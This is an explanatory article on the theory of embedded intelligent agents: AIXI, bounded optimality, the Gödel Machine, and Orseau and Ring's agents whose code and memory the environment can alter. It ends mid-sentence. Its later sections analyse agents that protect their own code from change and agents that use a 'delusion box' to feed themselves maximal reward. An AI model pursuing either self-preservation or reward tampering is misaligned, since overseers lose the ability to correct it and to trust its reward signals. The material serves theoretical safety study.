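# Space-time-embedded agents: agents computed by their own environment

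## Agents, environments and the machine that runs the agent

A space-time-embedded agent is a program stored and run by the environment in which it acts. Events in that environment therefore determine how much the agent computes and whether it continues to exist. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), a paper in the mathematical theory of general intelligence. Researchers in that field try to write an equation for the best possible agent before considering how to build it. Earlier equations assumed that the agent ran on a machine separate from its environment, and Orseau and Ring dropped that assumption.

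### The loop of action and observation

The standard picture has two parts, an agent and an environment, which take turns. At time step t the agent outputs an action, the environment returns an observation, and then step t + 1 begins. For example, a thermostat's actions are "heater on" and "heater off", its observations are temperature readings, and its environment is everything that affects the next reading, including the room, the weather and anyone who opens the window.

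The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. After three steps, the thermostat's history might be: on, 18°; on, 19°; off, 19°. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from the history. One crude policy is "on if the last reading was below 19° or if there is no reading yet, otherwise off", which ignores all but the latest reading. A better policy could use earlier readings to detect that the room cools faster at night. A policy can also be random, in which case π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h.

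The environment distribution, ρ, likewise gives the probability ρ(o | ha) of each observation o, given the history h and the action a that the agent has just taken. In a fully predictable environment, one observation has probability 1 at each step.

In the embedded definitions, "policy" means everything in the agent's memory, both code and recollections, rather than only a rule. The term covers both because they are stored in the same place and the same events can alter them.

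### Scoring a policy

The utility function, u, assigns every history a number between 0 and 1, which gives theorists a standard for comparing policies. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) shows that u can describe several kinds of agent. For a reinforcement-learning agent, u is the reward, which arrives as part of the latest observation. For a goal-seeking agent, u is 1 at the step where the agent reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. Because u applies to whole histories, it can also score things that no single observation shows, such as whether the temperature has held steady for an hour.

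A second function, the horizon function γ, sets how much each time step counts. Without it, an agent that runs forever could collect infinite total utility, and so could a much worse agent, which would leave no way of ranking the two. Orseau and Ring therefore choose weights that add up to 1 over all time. For their goal-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau halve the weight at each step, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on when scaled to add up to 1. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* uses a more general form, with utility between 0 and 1 and weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step.

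Suppose the thermostat earns a utility of 1 whenever the reading is at least 19°, and 0 otherwise. The history above then has utilities 0, 1 and 1, and its score over the three steps is

0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8 = 0.375.

A room that was warm at the first step, cold at the second and warm again at the third would score 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 0.625. Both histories contain two warm readings, but the second scores higher because one of them came at the first step. No history can score more than 0.875 over three steps, because the remaining 0.125 is the combined weight of all later steps.

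Where chance plays a part, the score of a policy is an average over the histories that might result. If the heater has a one-in-five chance of failing before the third reading, so that the reading drops to 18°, the expected score of the first history falls to 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.35. In general, the value V of a policy π after a history h is

V(π, h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₒ ρ(o | ha) [ γₜ u(hao) + V(π, hao) ].

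The square bracket in the formula contains the weighted utility of the step that has just ended plus the value of everything after it. The sum over o averages this over the observations the environment might return, and the sum over a averages the result over the actions the policy might produce. V appears on both sides because the same calculation repeats at the next step with a history one step longer. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value at the start, when the history is empty.

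Which policy scores highest depends on the set of policies being compared, and that set depends on the machine that runs the agent. A thermostat chip can run some programs but lacks the memory for others, and some would take longer than the winter to choose their first action.

### Turing machines and reference machines

The computer that runs an agent's policy, real or idealised, is its reference machine. The usual idealisation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. The entry *Turing Machines* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out its parts: a tape divided into squares, each with one symbol on it; a head that scans one square at a time; a finite number of internal states; and a table of rules. Each rule says what to do for one combination of state and scanned symbol, namely which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state to go into next. The encyclopedia's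 smallest example writes 0101… for ever. It starts in state 1 on a tape of blanks, where a blank counts as 0, and needs only two rules:

| State | Symbol under the head | Symbol to write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | right | 1 |

In state 1 the machine writes a 0, steps right and goes into state 2. There it finds another blank, writes a 1, steps right and returns to state 1. (The full table has two more rules, for a head that finds a 1, but on a blank tape this never happens.)

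The model is deliberately unrealistic in giving the machine an endless tape and no limit on its number of steps. Turing wanted to know what a machine could compute at all, regardless of memory or time. According to the encyclopedia, some functions that are computable in this sense may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. An agent run on such a machine has unlimited memory, and its environment stands still while it computes, even for a trillion steps, then takes up the action as though no time had passed. Theorists who want a more realistic model limit the computation steps per interaction to t̃ and the length of the agent's program to l̃ bits.

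Turing also showed that one machine can simulate any other. His universal machine stores the other machine's rule table, in coded form, on one part of its tape. On another part it writes a series of snapshots of that machine, each recording the tape contents, head position and current state. It repeatedly searches the coded table for the rule that fits the latest snapshot and writes out the next one. A universal machine's program is therefore a string of symbols on the same tape as its data. Anything that can write to the program's part of the tape can change the program, including the environment if the tape belongs to it.

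### Short programs and the universal prior

The thermostat's designer could probably write down a fair ρ for a living room. A generally intelligent agent would have to cope with environments that nobody has described to it, so it needs initial probabilities for all the environments it might be in. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign them that favours simple hypotheses, with simplicity measured by the length of a computer program.

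The measure is called Kolmogorov complexity, or algorithmic complexity. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts, on some fixed universal machine. A short program can produce a million-bit string that repeats 01 throughout, for example "write 01, 500,000 times". The number 500,000 takes nineteen binary digits, and the instruction to repeat takes some dozens or hundreds more, depending on the machine. For a string that records a thousand coin tosses, beginning 0110111001010001, the shortest program is almost certainly one that contains the whole string and an instruction to print it. That program is a little over a thousand bits long, so the shorter string is the more complex one.

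The "almost certainly" follows from a counting argument. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs of under 990 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

The length of a string's shortest program can depend on the choice of universal machine. Lewandowski and colleagues note that the difference between two machines never exceeds a constant that is the same for all strings. A program written for one machine can run on the other with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length does not depend on the string. The constant hardly matters for a string of a million bits. For a string of twenty bits, the translator may be longer than everything else together, and then "simple" means little more than "simple on this machine". Another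 drawback is that no program can compute the complexity of every string, because no program can tell in every case whether a shorter candidate that is still running will ever halt.

The universal prior gives each program that might be the environment a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. As an artificial example, suppose the thermostat's world is one of three programs. In program A, which is 10 bits long, the heater always works. In program B, 12 bits long, it breaks down for good at the third step. In program C, 13 bits long, it fails at every third step and works in between. The weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, which gives A a probability of about 73%, B 18% and C 9%. Then the heater fails at the third step. This rules out A, and B and C now share all the probability, still in the ratio 2 : 1. If the heater works at the fourth step,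 B is ruled out too, leaving only C.

Ring and Orseau define a program as consistent with a history if it outputs the history's observations when given the history's actions as input. The probability of a history is the summed weight of the programs consistent with it. The sum runs over infinitely many programs, but a coding rule that no program may be the beginning of another keeps the total from exceeding 1. Orseau and Ring recommend thinking of ρ as a universal prior of this kind, adjusted for whatever people already know about the world. They also allow ρ to be an accurate model of the real world, though they doubt that anyone has one.

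### Where the computation happens

The loop does not specify which machine computes the number π(a | h) in the value formula, or where that machine is located. However, the formula tacitly places this reference machine outside the environment, where nothing that happens in the environment can affect it. This is called the separate-machine assumption, and the formula needs it because the environment affects the agent only through observations and the rule π stays the same at every step, whatever has happened before.

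Every real program runs on a machine that is part of its environment. A thermostat's chip, for example, is in the room that the thermostat heats. A power cut stops the computation along with the heater, enough heat will make the chip fail, and someone who opens the window could also replace the software. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to illustrate the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons and watches the screen, but he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is made of the same material as the rest of it, and is smaller than it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same comparison for AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, which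 plans with the universal prior and unlimited computation. Like Alexei, AIXI interacts with its environment from outside.

In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that assuming the agent runs on a separate machine does less harm in many cases than one might think. Such an agent can still foresee that a falling anvil will crush its body, since its sensors and limbs belong to the environment, and that it will receive no rewards afterwards. It cannot foresee an event that changes how it thinks. Orseau thinks the traditional framework would be quite safe to use if a robot's skull never broke or aged and protected its contents from heat and magnetic fields. But he expects advanced artificial agents to face vast numbers of attempts to crack and modify them, and source code is easier to tamper with than a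 brain. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may tend towards very risky behaviour if it fails to recognise that outside events might alter its memory or computing device.

An agent's program may be stored in the environment's memory, where it can be changed, while an outside machine still runs it. Orseau and Ring call such an agent space-embedded. If the environment also runs the program, the agent is space-time-embedded.

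They compare the traditional framework to dualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dualism* defines as the theory that mind and body are fundamentally different kinds of things. They compare their own framework to physicalism, which the encyclopedia's entry *Physicalism* describes as "the thesis that everything is physical". The comparison is only about where the thinking happens in each model, so accepting either model doesn't commit anyone to a view about consciousness.

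Researchers have developed four views of how an agent relates to the machine that runs it. AIXI, the Gödel Machine and bounded optimality all keep the agent on a machine separate from the environment. The Gödel Machine is a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement, and bounded optimality is the property of being the best program that a given machine can run, counting the program's running time. Under Orseau and Ring's 2012 definition, the environment stores and computes the whole agent, and the agent's designers choose only its initial program. Lewandowski and colleagues also have the environment simulate the agent, but they keep a boundary with inputs and outputs between the two and give the agent a finite memory. Wyeth and Hutter have the agent predict its own actions together with its observations, as does *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*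 (2025). Both works leave the computation behind those predictions unlimited.

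## The agent on a separate machine: AIXI, bounded optimality and the Gödel Machine

If the agent's computer is kept out of the environment, a theorist can ask what the best agent would do before asking what any particular computer could do. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the first question is already hard. With unlimited computing power, a machine could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to its end, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would still not be trivial, because nobody has defined those problems well enough. His proposed definition was AIXI, which he first described in 2000. AIXI ignores how much computation an agent needs, while AIXI-tl, bounded optimality and the Gödel Machine account for it in different ways.

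### AIXI

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment reads them and writes observations on the other. Each observation includes a numerical reward, r. Each machine also has a private work tape, which the other can neither read nor alter. Each machine waits for the other to finish writing before it takes its next turn.

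An agent that knew the true probabilities of its environment could find its best action by working back from the end of its life. AIXI does not know them and uses the universal prior instead. Let ξ(o | ha) be the probability of the next observation under that prior. The value of the best possible play after a history h is then

V*(h) = maxₐ Σₒ ξ(o | ha) [ r + V*(hao) ],

and AIXI takes the action that gives the maximum. (After the last step of its life the value is 0.) The best action takes the place of the average over actions in the formula for a fixed policy, and AIXI chooses afresh at every later step, in the light of what it would have observed by then.

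This is enough to make AIXI explore without a separate rule for exploration. For example, suppose that only two programs could be the environment, and that both describe a world with two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 1 under program P and 0 under program Q. Q is one bit shorter, so it has probability 2/3 and P has 1/3. With one pull remaining, the right lever has an expected reward of only 1/3, so AIXI pulls the left. With three pulls remaining, AIXI can start with the right lever. If it gets a reward, it keeps pulling that lever and gets 3 in total. If not, it switches to the left lever and gets 1 from the last two pulls. The expected total is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1, or about 1.67, compared with 1.5 for starting on the left, so AIXI tries the right lever first.

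The real AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, and no computer can complete that sum. A computer can approximate the sum and will eventually settle on the right action, but according to Hutter the process is extremely slow and nobody can ever be sure that it has finished.

Hutter shows that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment. He also shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality does not guarantee that AIXI does well in every environment, because an agent can make a mistake it cannot correct. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in another, so any first action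 fails completely in one of the two. Hutter does not count this against AIXI, because no agent that starts without knowledge of its environment can avoid it. He also claims that no program can learn or solve problems significantly faster than AIXI, but he presents this as a claim still to be made precise, not as a theorem.

"Faster" here means in fewer interactions with the environment, regardless of computation time. Hutter illustrates the difference with code-breaking. AIXI has very little to learn in order to read a message encrypted with a public key, since a short program can find the key's two prime factors and then decode the message. Finding the factors is extremely slow, but the environment does not change until AIXI acts.

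### Legg's measure of intelligence

AIXI's formula picks out one ideal agent, but with a small change it can also give every other agent a score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) first lists ten definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and summarizes what they have in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Practically every definition Legg and Hutter know of treats intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with something external to it, so the boundary between agent and environment is older than AIXI. They let the environment signal the goal through rewards because stating it in words would require the agent to understand language, which even a dog or a cat does not do well enough.

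Orseau and Ring set out the resulting measure, which amounts to

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

The sum runs over all computable environments ν whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in ν, and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, so simpler environments have more weight. For example, a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32, and an 8-bit environment has a weight of 1/256. Together, these two environments add about 0.029 to the sum for a policy that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, but only about 0.007 if those rewards are swapped.

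AIXI has the highest score on this measure. The score doesn't depend on how long a policy takes to choose its actions, so two policies that always take the same actions score the same even if one needs a second for each action and the other a century. Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent designed to this standard would compute forever and never act. The score is also difficult to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) observe in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can only approach it in the limit.

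### AIXI-tl

Hutter's own remedy was AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could run. It considers only programs that are at most l̃ bits long and need at most t̃ computation steps for each action. Running them all is simple in principle. The difficulty is to tell which of their suggested actions is best, because no program can compute the expected reward exactly. Hutter therefore has each program output a number w along with its action, as an estimate of the reward it will earn from then on. A program that always gave an enormous estimate would win every time, so he admits only programs with a proof that w never exceeds the true expected reward under the universal prior. The procedure is as follows:

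1. Before the first action, write out every string of a chosen length L, treat each one as a possible proof, and keep the programs that some valid proof shows never to overrate themselves.
2. Discard any program longer than l̃ bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history so far for t̃ steps. If a program has not finished by then, set its w to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest w, receive the next observation, and return to step 3.

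The set-up time is proportional to L² × 2^L, and the time for each action after that is proportional to t̃ × 2^l̃. If l̃ is only 100 bits, about enough to store a twelve-letter word, there are about 10³⁰ possible programs. Suppose all of them passed the test and t̃ is a million steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would then need about 40 billion years for each action. The set-up would typically take far longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

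Hutter proves that AIXI-tl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a proof of length L or less. He cautions that AIXI-tl may pass over a program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate in the time allowed. He also notes that the programs must take over from one another in the middle of a plan, which he compares to continuing another player's game of chess.

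The limits apply to each candidate program, but AIXI-tl as a whole may use 2^l̃ times as many steps as any one of them. The extra steps run on the outside machine, and the environment still does not advance until they finish.

### Bounded optimality

In 1995, five years before Hutter described AIXI, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had defined a standard for agents whose environment does not wait. They start with an architecture, M, which is a particular machine with a particular speed and memory. At every time step M takes the agent's program π, its internal state I and the latest observation, runs the program for a moment, and returns a new internal state and an action:

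(Iₜ₊₁, aₜ) = M(π, Iₜ, oₜ).

The machine can carry out only a finite number of instructions in each time step. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of the step, the agent takes a default action, either doing nothing or repeating its previous action, and the program resumes its calculation at the next step. The environment keeps changing in the meantime, so an action may respond to something the agent observed many steps earlier.

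Russell and Subramanian distinguish behaviour that is computable from behaviour that is feasible on M. It is computable if some program eventually produces the right actions, and feasible if some program produces them on time. Their example is tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer. A program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time while still calculating. A bounded-optimal agent is the best of the programs that M can actually run:

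π* = arg max V(π, M, **E**), over all programs π that M can run.

Here "arg max" picks out the program with the highest value, and V(π, M, **E**) is the average utility of what happens when M runs π in the environments **E**, weighted by their probabilities. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, and at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules. So some program always meets the standard, though Russell and Subramanian don't know which one does for chess.

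For simpler tasks, Russell and Subramanian can prove which program is best. In one task, a mail-sorting machine reads a handwritten postcode and must send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. The designer has several procedures for reading postcodes, each with a known running time and a known quality, which is the average reward it earns if it finishes in time. Suppose one procedure takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. With a fixed deadline, they prove that the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. This is the 5-second procedure if the deadline is 6 seconds, and the 7-second procedure if it is 8 seconds. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the reward by c, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting c times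 its running time.

An unpredictable deadline makes the problem harder. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The machine could also run all three procedures, fastest first, and use the best answer it has when the letter arrives. Russell and Subramanian calculate that this also has an expected value of 0.25.

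These proofs cover only tasks that divide into separate episodes, so that one letter has no effect on the next. Such tasks are far from general intelligence, but the definition is not limited to them.

### The Gödel Machine

Russell and Subramanian leave the designer to find the best program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives this task to the agent. A Gödel Machine starts with software that need not be very good and rewrites any part of that software as soon as it proves that the change is worthwhile.

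One string of bits, s, describes the whole state of the machine. It includes a clock, the latest input x, the latest output y, and the software p. Part of the software deals with the environment, and another part searches for proofs. At each time step the state changes according to

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)),

where Env is the state of the environment and F is a rule built into the hardware, like the rule table of a Turing machine. The environment acts on the machine through the input x, and x changes only after the software has asked for an input. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of all rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life at time T:

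u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

The software includes the axioms its proofs start from. Hardware axioms describe F. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer, the number that shows which instruction comes next, increases by one at each step unless the program calls for a jump. Reward axioms give the value of inputs and the penalties for actions and computations, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Environment axioms state whatever the designer knows about how inputs depend on earlier outputs. The designer may know only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, or may know enough to predict every input. Further axioms cover arithmetic, probability, the utility function and the initial contents of the storage, including the software itself. A program can contain its own description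 without circularity, since a program can print its own text.

The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of time that depends on its initial probability. They can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or reading the machine's own storage. Alongside the proof, the searcher writes a candidate program called *switchprog*, which would rewrite the software. It is looking for a proof of the following statement, the target theorem:

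u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

At time t₁, the machine runs *switchprog* if the switchbit is 1 and otherwise continues with its present software. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If the check finishes too late, the machine does not switch.

Thinking can lower the agent's utility in two ways. The reward axioms can assign a penalty to every instruction, including those of the proof searcher. The search also uses up time steps in a limited lifetime, when better software might already have been earning rewards.

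The value for switchbit = 0 includes everything the present software might do later, such as finding an even better rewrite. Schmidhuber uses this to derive his global optimality theorem, which says that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for another one. The proof must also account for all later rewrites by the new software, so the machine needs a way to rely on its successors.

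Schmidhuber gives an example in which the Gödel Machine starts with AIXI-tl as its problem solver, in an environment where pressing a lever earns a reward. AIXI-tl would earn nothing until it had completed its enormous set-up. Suppose the machine runs for a million steps, the lever pays 1 per step, and no other action pays anything. Soon after step 1,000, the proof searcher finds that switching to the lever at step 1,100 would earn 998,900. Waiting for a later rewrite would earn less, because the lever never pays more than 1 per step. The proof is short, and the machine abandons the set-up. Hutter's analysis treats the set-up time as a constant that stops mattering in the long run, but the Gödel Machine's utility function counts every step.

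The theorem guarantees that any rewrite the machine makes is good, but not that it will make any. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine has to ignore an improvement if no proof exists or if it cannot find the proof in time. Orseau told MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that he thinks the design is very nice but too loosely formalised to tell whether and how it really works. He also thinks the search would be far too slow, because the machine must search for a proof for every candidate rewrite, while simpler methods would only have to run each candidate and look at the result.

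### An agent that rewrites itself within fixed limits

Orseau and Ring combine Legg's measure with bounded optimality and let the agent rewrite itself, as the Gödel Machine does. They divide Russell and Subramanian's architecture into a reference machine, a time limit of t̃ steps per interaction, and a memory of l̃ bits, which has to hold both the agent's code and everything it remembers.

At each step the current policy πₜ receives only the latest observation. It outputs an action together with a complete new policy, πₜ₊₁, which takes over at the next step. If it exceeds either limit, the machine substitutes default values. The value of a policy is

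V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁) Σₒ ρ(o | ha) [ γₜ u(hao) + V(πₜ₊₁, hao) ],

where the first sum runs over all pairs of an action and a next policy. The best agent is the first policy, π₁, that has the highest value at the start and keeps within the limits. The formula is the one for the value of a fixed policy with one change, which is that the policy on the right is the successor that the agent has written for itself.

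This agent also remembers by rewriting its policy. To keep an earlier observation, it has to copy that observation into the next policy. Suppose a thermostat has 1,000 bits of memory, its code takes up 700 of them, and each temperature reading takes up 5. It can then keep 60 readings. If it shortens its code to 600 bits, it can keep 80, but the shorter code may be slower and exceed the time limit. The optimal agent makes the trade-offs that give the highest expected utility.

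No program can solve the equation in general, but the solution is a program that runs within the limits t̃ and l̃. AIXI-tl, by contrast, needs far more time than it allows its candidate programs. The agent still runs on a machine outside the environment. It affects ρ only through its actions, and nothing in the environment can alter its code or the two limits.

The agents differ in how much they can change about themselves:

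| Agent | Fixed from outside | What can change as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | A machine with unlimited speed and memory; the planning rule | The history, and with it the probability of each program |
| AIXI-tl | The machine; the limits t̃, l̃ and L; the proof checker and the rule for choosing between programs | Which program supplies the action |
| Bounded-optimal agent | The architecture, with its speed and memory; the program | The internal state |
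| Gödel Machine | The hardware rule F, the clock and any limit on storage | All the software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function |
| Self-modifying agent of Orseau and Ring | The reference machine; the limits t̃ and l̃ | The whole policy, at every step |

Russell and Subramanian's definition does not mention self-modification, but Orseau and Ring think it reasonable to assume that it allows programs that improve themselves.

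### What the separate machine makes possible

Because these agents run on a separate machine, a theorist can describe one completely without mentioning any environment. The same agent can then be put in different environments, which lets Legg's measure compare agents across infinitely many of them. The inputs and outputs are also explicit, so a theorist can see what the agent knew and did at each step. Orseau and Ring accept that for AI with a narrow purpose, their own framework might be a step backward from Russell's, because it hides this loop of inputs and outputs and makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

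The proofs of optimality also rely on the separate machine. Russell and Subramanian's theorems assume that each procedure's running time is known in advance. If hot weather slowed the mail sorter's chip, a 5-second procedure might take 7 seconds and miss a 6-second deadline. AIXI-tl needs a machine that always completes t̃ steps for every program, and the Gödel Machine needs hardware that behaves as its axioms describe. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests axioms that give the probability of each result. The designer would then need to know those probabilities.

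An agent on a separate machine can still foresee the destruction of its body, as Orseau concedes with his example of the falling anvil. AIXI's formula covers this case unchanged. Suppose ten steps remain, each gives a reward of 1 while the body works, and an anvil will hit the body after the second step unless AIXI moves. AIXI earns 2 if it stays and 9 if it gives up one step's reward to move out of the way. Any program that describes this world correctly gives blank observations and no reward after the anvil hits the body, whatever actions follow, so AIXI moves.

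To do this, AIXI must already have good reason to expect the anvil. Hutter discusses a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good. Because it cannot learn from the experience, he concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive, just as animals have reflexes or a protected childhood.

Orseau's concession applies only while the agent's brain is safe. Suppose the danger is a strong magnet that would scramble the robot's program but leave its body intact. The route past the magnet offers a reward of 1 at each of the ten remaining steps, and a detour misses one of them. AIXI's formula gives the first route a value of 10 and the detour 9, because it includes a best choice at every later step and cannot represent a change in how the agent chooses. AIXI would therefore walk past the magnet, and its later rewards would depend on what the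 scrambled program did.

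## The agent computed by its environment: Orseau and Ring's definition

AIXI walks past the magnet because its formula assumes that it will always choose the same way. A formula that accounts for the danger must include a policy that the environment can alter. Orseau and Ring developed such a formula in stages. They let the environment alter an agent's code in 2011 and its memory in 2012. They then combined the two, and finally had the environment compute the agent as well.

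### Altering the agent's code

In an earlier paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring studied an agent modelled on AIXI that could rewrite its own code. The environment could read the code but not change it. They asked whether such an agent would ever modify itself to its own detriment, which they called taking the Simpleton Gambit.

Ring and Orseau then gave the environment write access to the agent's code too, and called the result mortality. The environment stores the code, but an infinitely fast machine outside the environment runs it. At each step, the agent outputs an action and proposed code for its next step. The environment returns an observation and the code the agent will run next, which may differ from what the agent proposed.

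The simplest agent for this setting is the survival agent. Its utility is 1 as long as its code is identical to the code it started with, and 0 otherwise. It has a reason to explore, because knowledge of the environment helps it avoid danger, but in some environments it will stop exploring. Suppose action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step before the environment restores it, and action 1 is harmless. Once the agent considers such an environment probable enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it will not find out if action 0 later becomes safe or even useful.

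Other agents can come to behave like survival agents. Ring and Orseau also introduce the delusion box, which represents any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs before they reach it. A reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, if not sooner. From then on, its reward is secure unless something alters its code. Ring and Orseau examine a special case in which the only possible alteration turns the agent into a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent then receives 1 exactly as long as its code is intact. The survival agent's utility function gives the same values, so the two agents behave identically. Ring and Orseau expect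 real reinforcement-learning agents to do the same under reasonable circumstances, but their argument covers only the special case.

They found one exception, an agent whose utility is the knowledge it gains about its environment. As Orseau explained to MIRI, an agent cannot give itself new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore avoids constant use of the box. It still has to protect its code to keep learning, but survival alone is not enough to maximize its utility.

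### Altering the agent's memory

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring instead kept the code safe and let the environment rewrite the agent's record of past actions and observations. They asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that its memories were false.

An agent can sometimes detect a counterfeit memory by running its own policy on the remembered observations and checking whether it would have taken the remembered actions. If a thermostat always switches the heater on after a reading below 19°, and its memory contains a reading of 18° followed by "off", the memory is counterfeit.

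An environment can easily get around this check. It lets the agent act normally for ten steps, then erases the last five from the agent's memory and changes the final remaining observation. The agent really took every action still in memory in response to the observations before it, so the check passes. The environment can repeat this forever, and the agent loses half of its experience without noticing.

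A reliable watch would reveal the missing steps, but it would not solve the problem. In some environments, a reinforcement-learning agent eventually settles into behaviour that a program can predict. The environment can then forge a past of the right length, including the actions the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can do this infinitely many times, both to this agent and to one whose goal is to predict its observations. The knowledge-seeking agent appears safe after a finite number of forgeries because no program can consistently predict its actions. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that this argument is incomplete, since they have not ruled out that some simple transformation of a true history would produce a false one that passes the check.

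In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) considers it more realistic to assume that an agent has a small amount of secure memory and a larger amount of vulnerable memory. The agent could keep secret keys in the secure part and use them to authenticate the contents of the rest. It would then have a strong reason to protect the secure part.

#### Why a fixed rule can fail

AIXI is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action after the same history. This doesn't hurt its performance when it runs on a machine separate from its environment. But Orseau and Ring prove that once the environment can write to the agent's memory, a deterministic policy may do much worse than choosing actions at random.

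Their proof uses a simple environment with two actions, left and right. The environment overwrites the agent's whole memory at every step. After the first step, it writes a particular observation, which carries a reward of 0. It records what the agent does next, say left, and writes the same observation again. From the third step on, left earns 0 and restores that observation, and right earns 1. A deterministic agent went left the first time it had these memory contents, so it goes left every time and never earns anything. It cannot switch after a hundred failures, because the environment overwrites any count it keeps. An agent that tosses a coin at each step earns 1/2 on average.

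Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as one divided by the number of actions. That is correct for two actions, but with ten actions their environment would reward nine of them, so the random agent's advantage is larger than they state.

Hibbard compares the result to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who follows a fixed rule loses every round to an opponent who has worked out the rule, but a player who chooses at random wins half the time against anyone. In his simulations, each player used a table to learn the other's behaviour, and the table grew when its owner won and shrank when its owner lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the table space and the other never recovered. The contest became stable when the players chose at random more often.

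#### What a memory is evidence of

An agent that knows its memory may be false also does not know how long it has existed, so it must consider which environments would have produced its present memory at any time. Orseau and Ring propose to score each environment by adding up the weights γₜ of all the steps at which it produces that memory. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and two environments are equally probable beforehand. Environment A writes the memory m at every step, and B writes it only at the third. If the agent finds m in its memory, A scores 1 and B scores 1/8, so A is eight times as probable as B, with a probability of about 89%.

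This works for an agent that only watches. If the agent also acts, its present memory depends on its earlier choices, which it can no longer see. To infer them, it has to simulate its earlier self, which was equally uncertain about the past and was choosing with the future in mind. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by treating all sequences of past actions of the same length as equally likely. They suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

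### The space-embedded agent

Orseau and Ring next exposed code and memory together, which in their terms means the whole policy. In their formula for a self-modifying agent on a separate machine, the policy πₜ outputs an action and its own successor, πₜ₊₁. In the new version, πₜ outputs an action a and only a candidate successor, π′ₜ₊₁. The environment receives both and returns an observation o together with the actual successor, πₜ₊₁:

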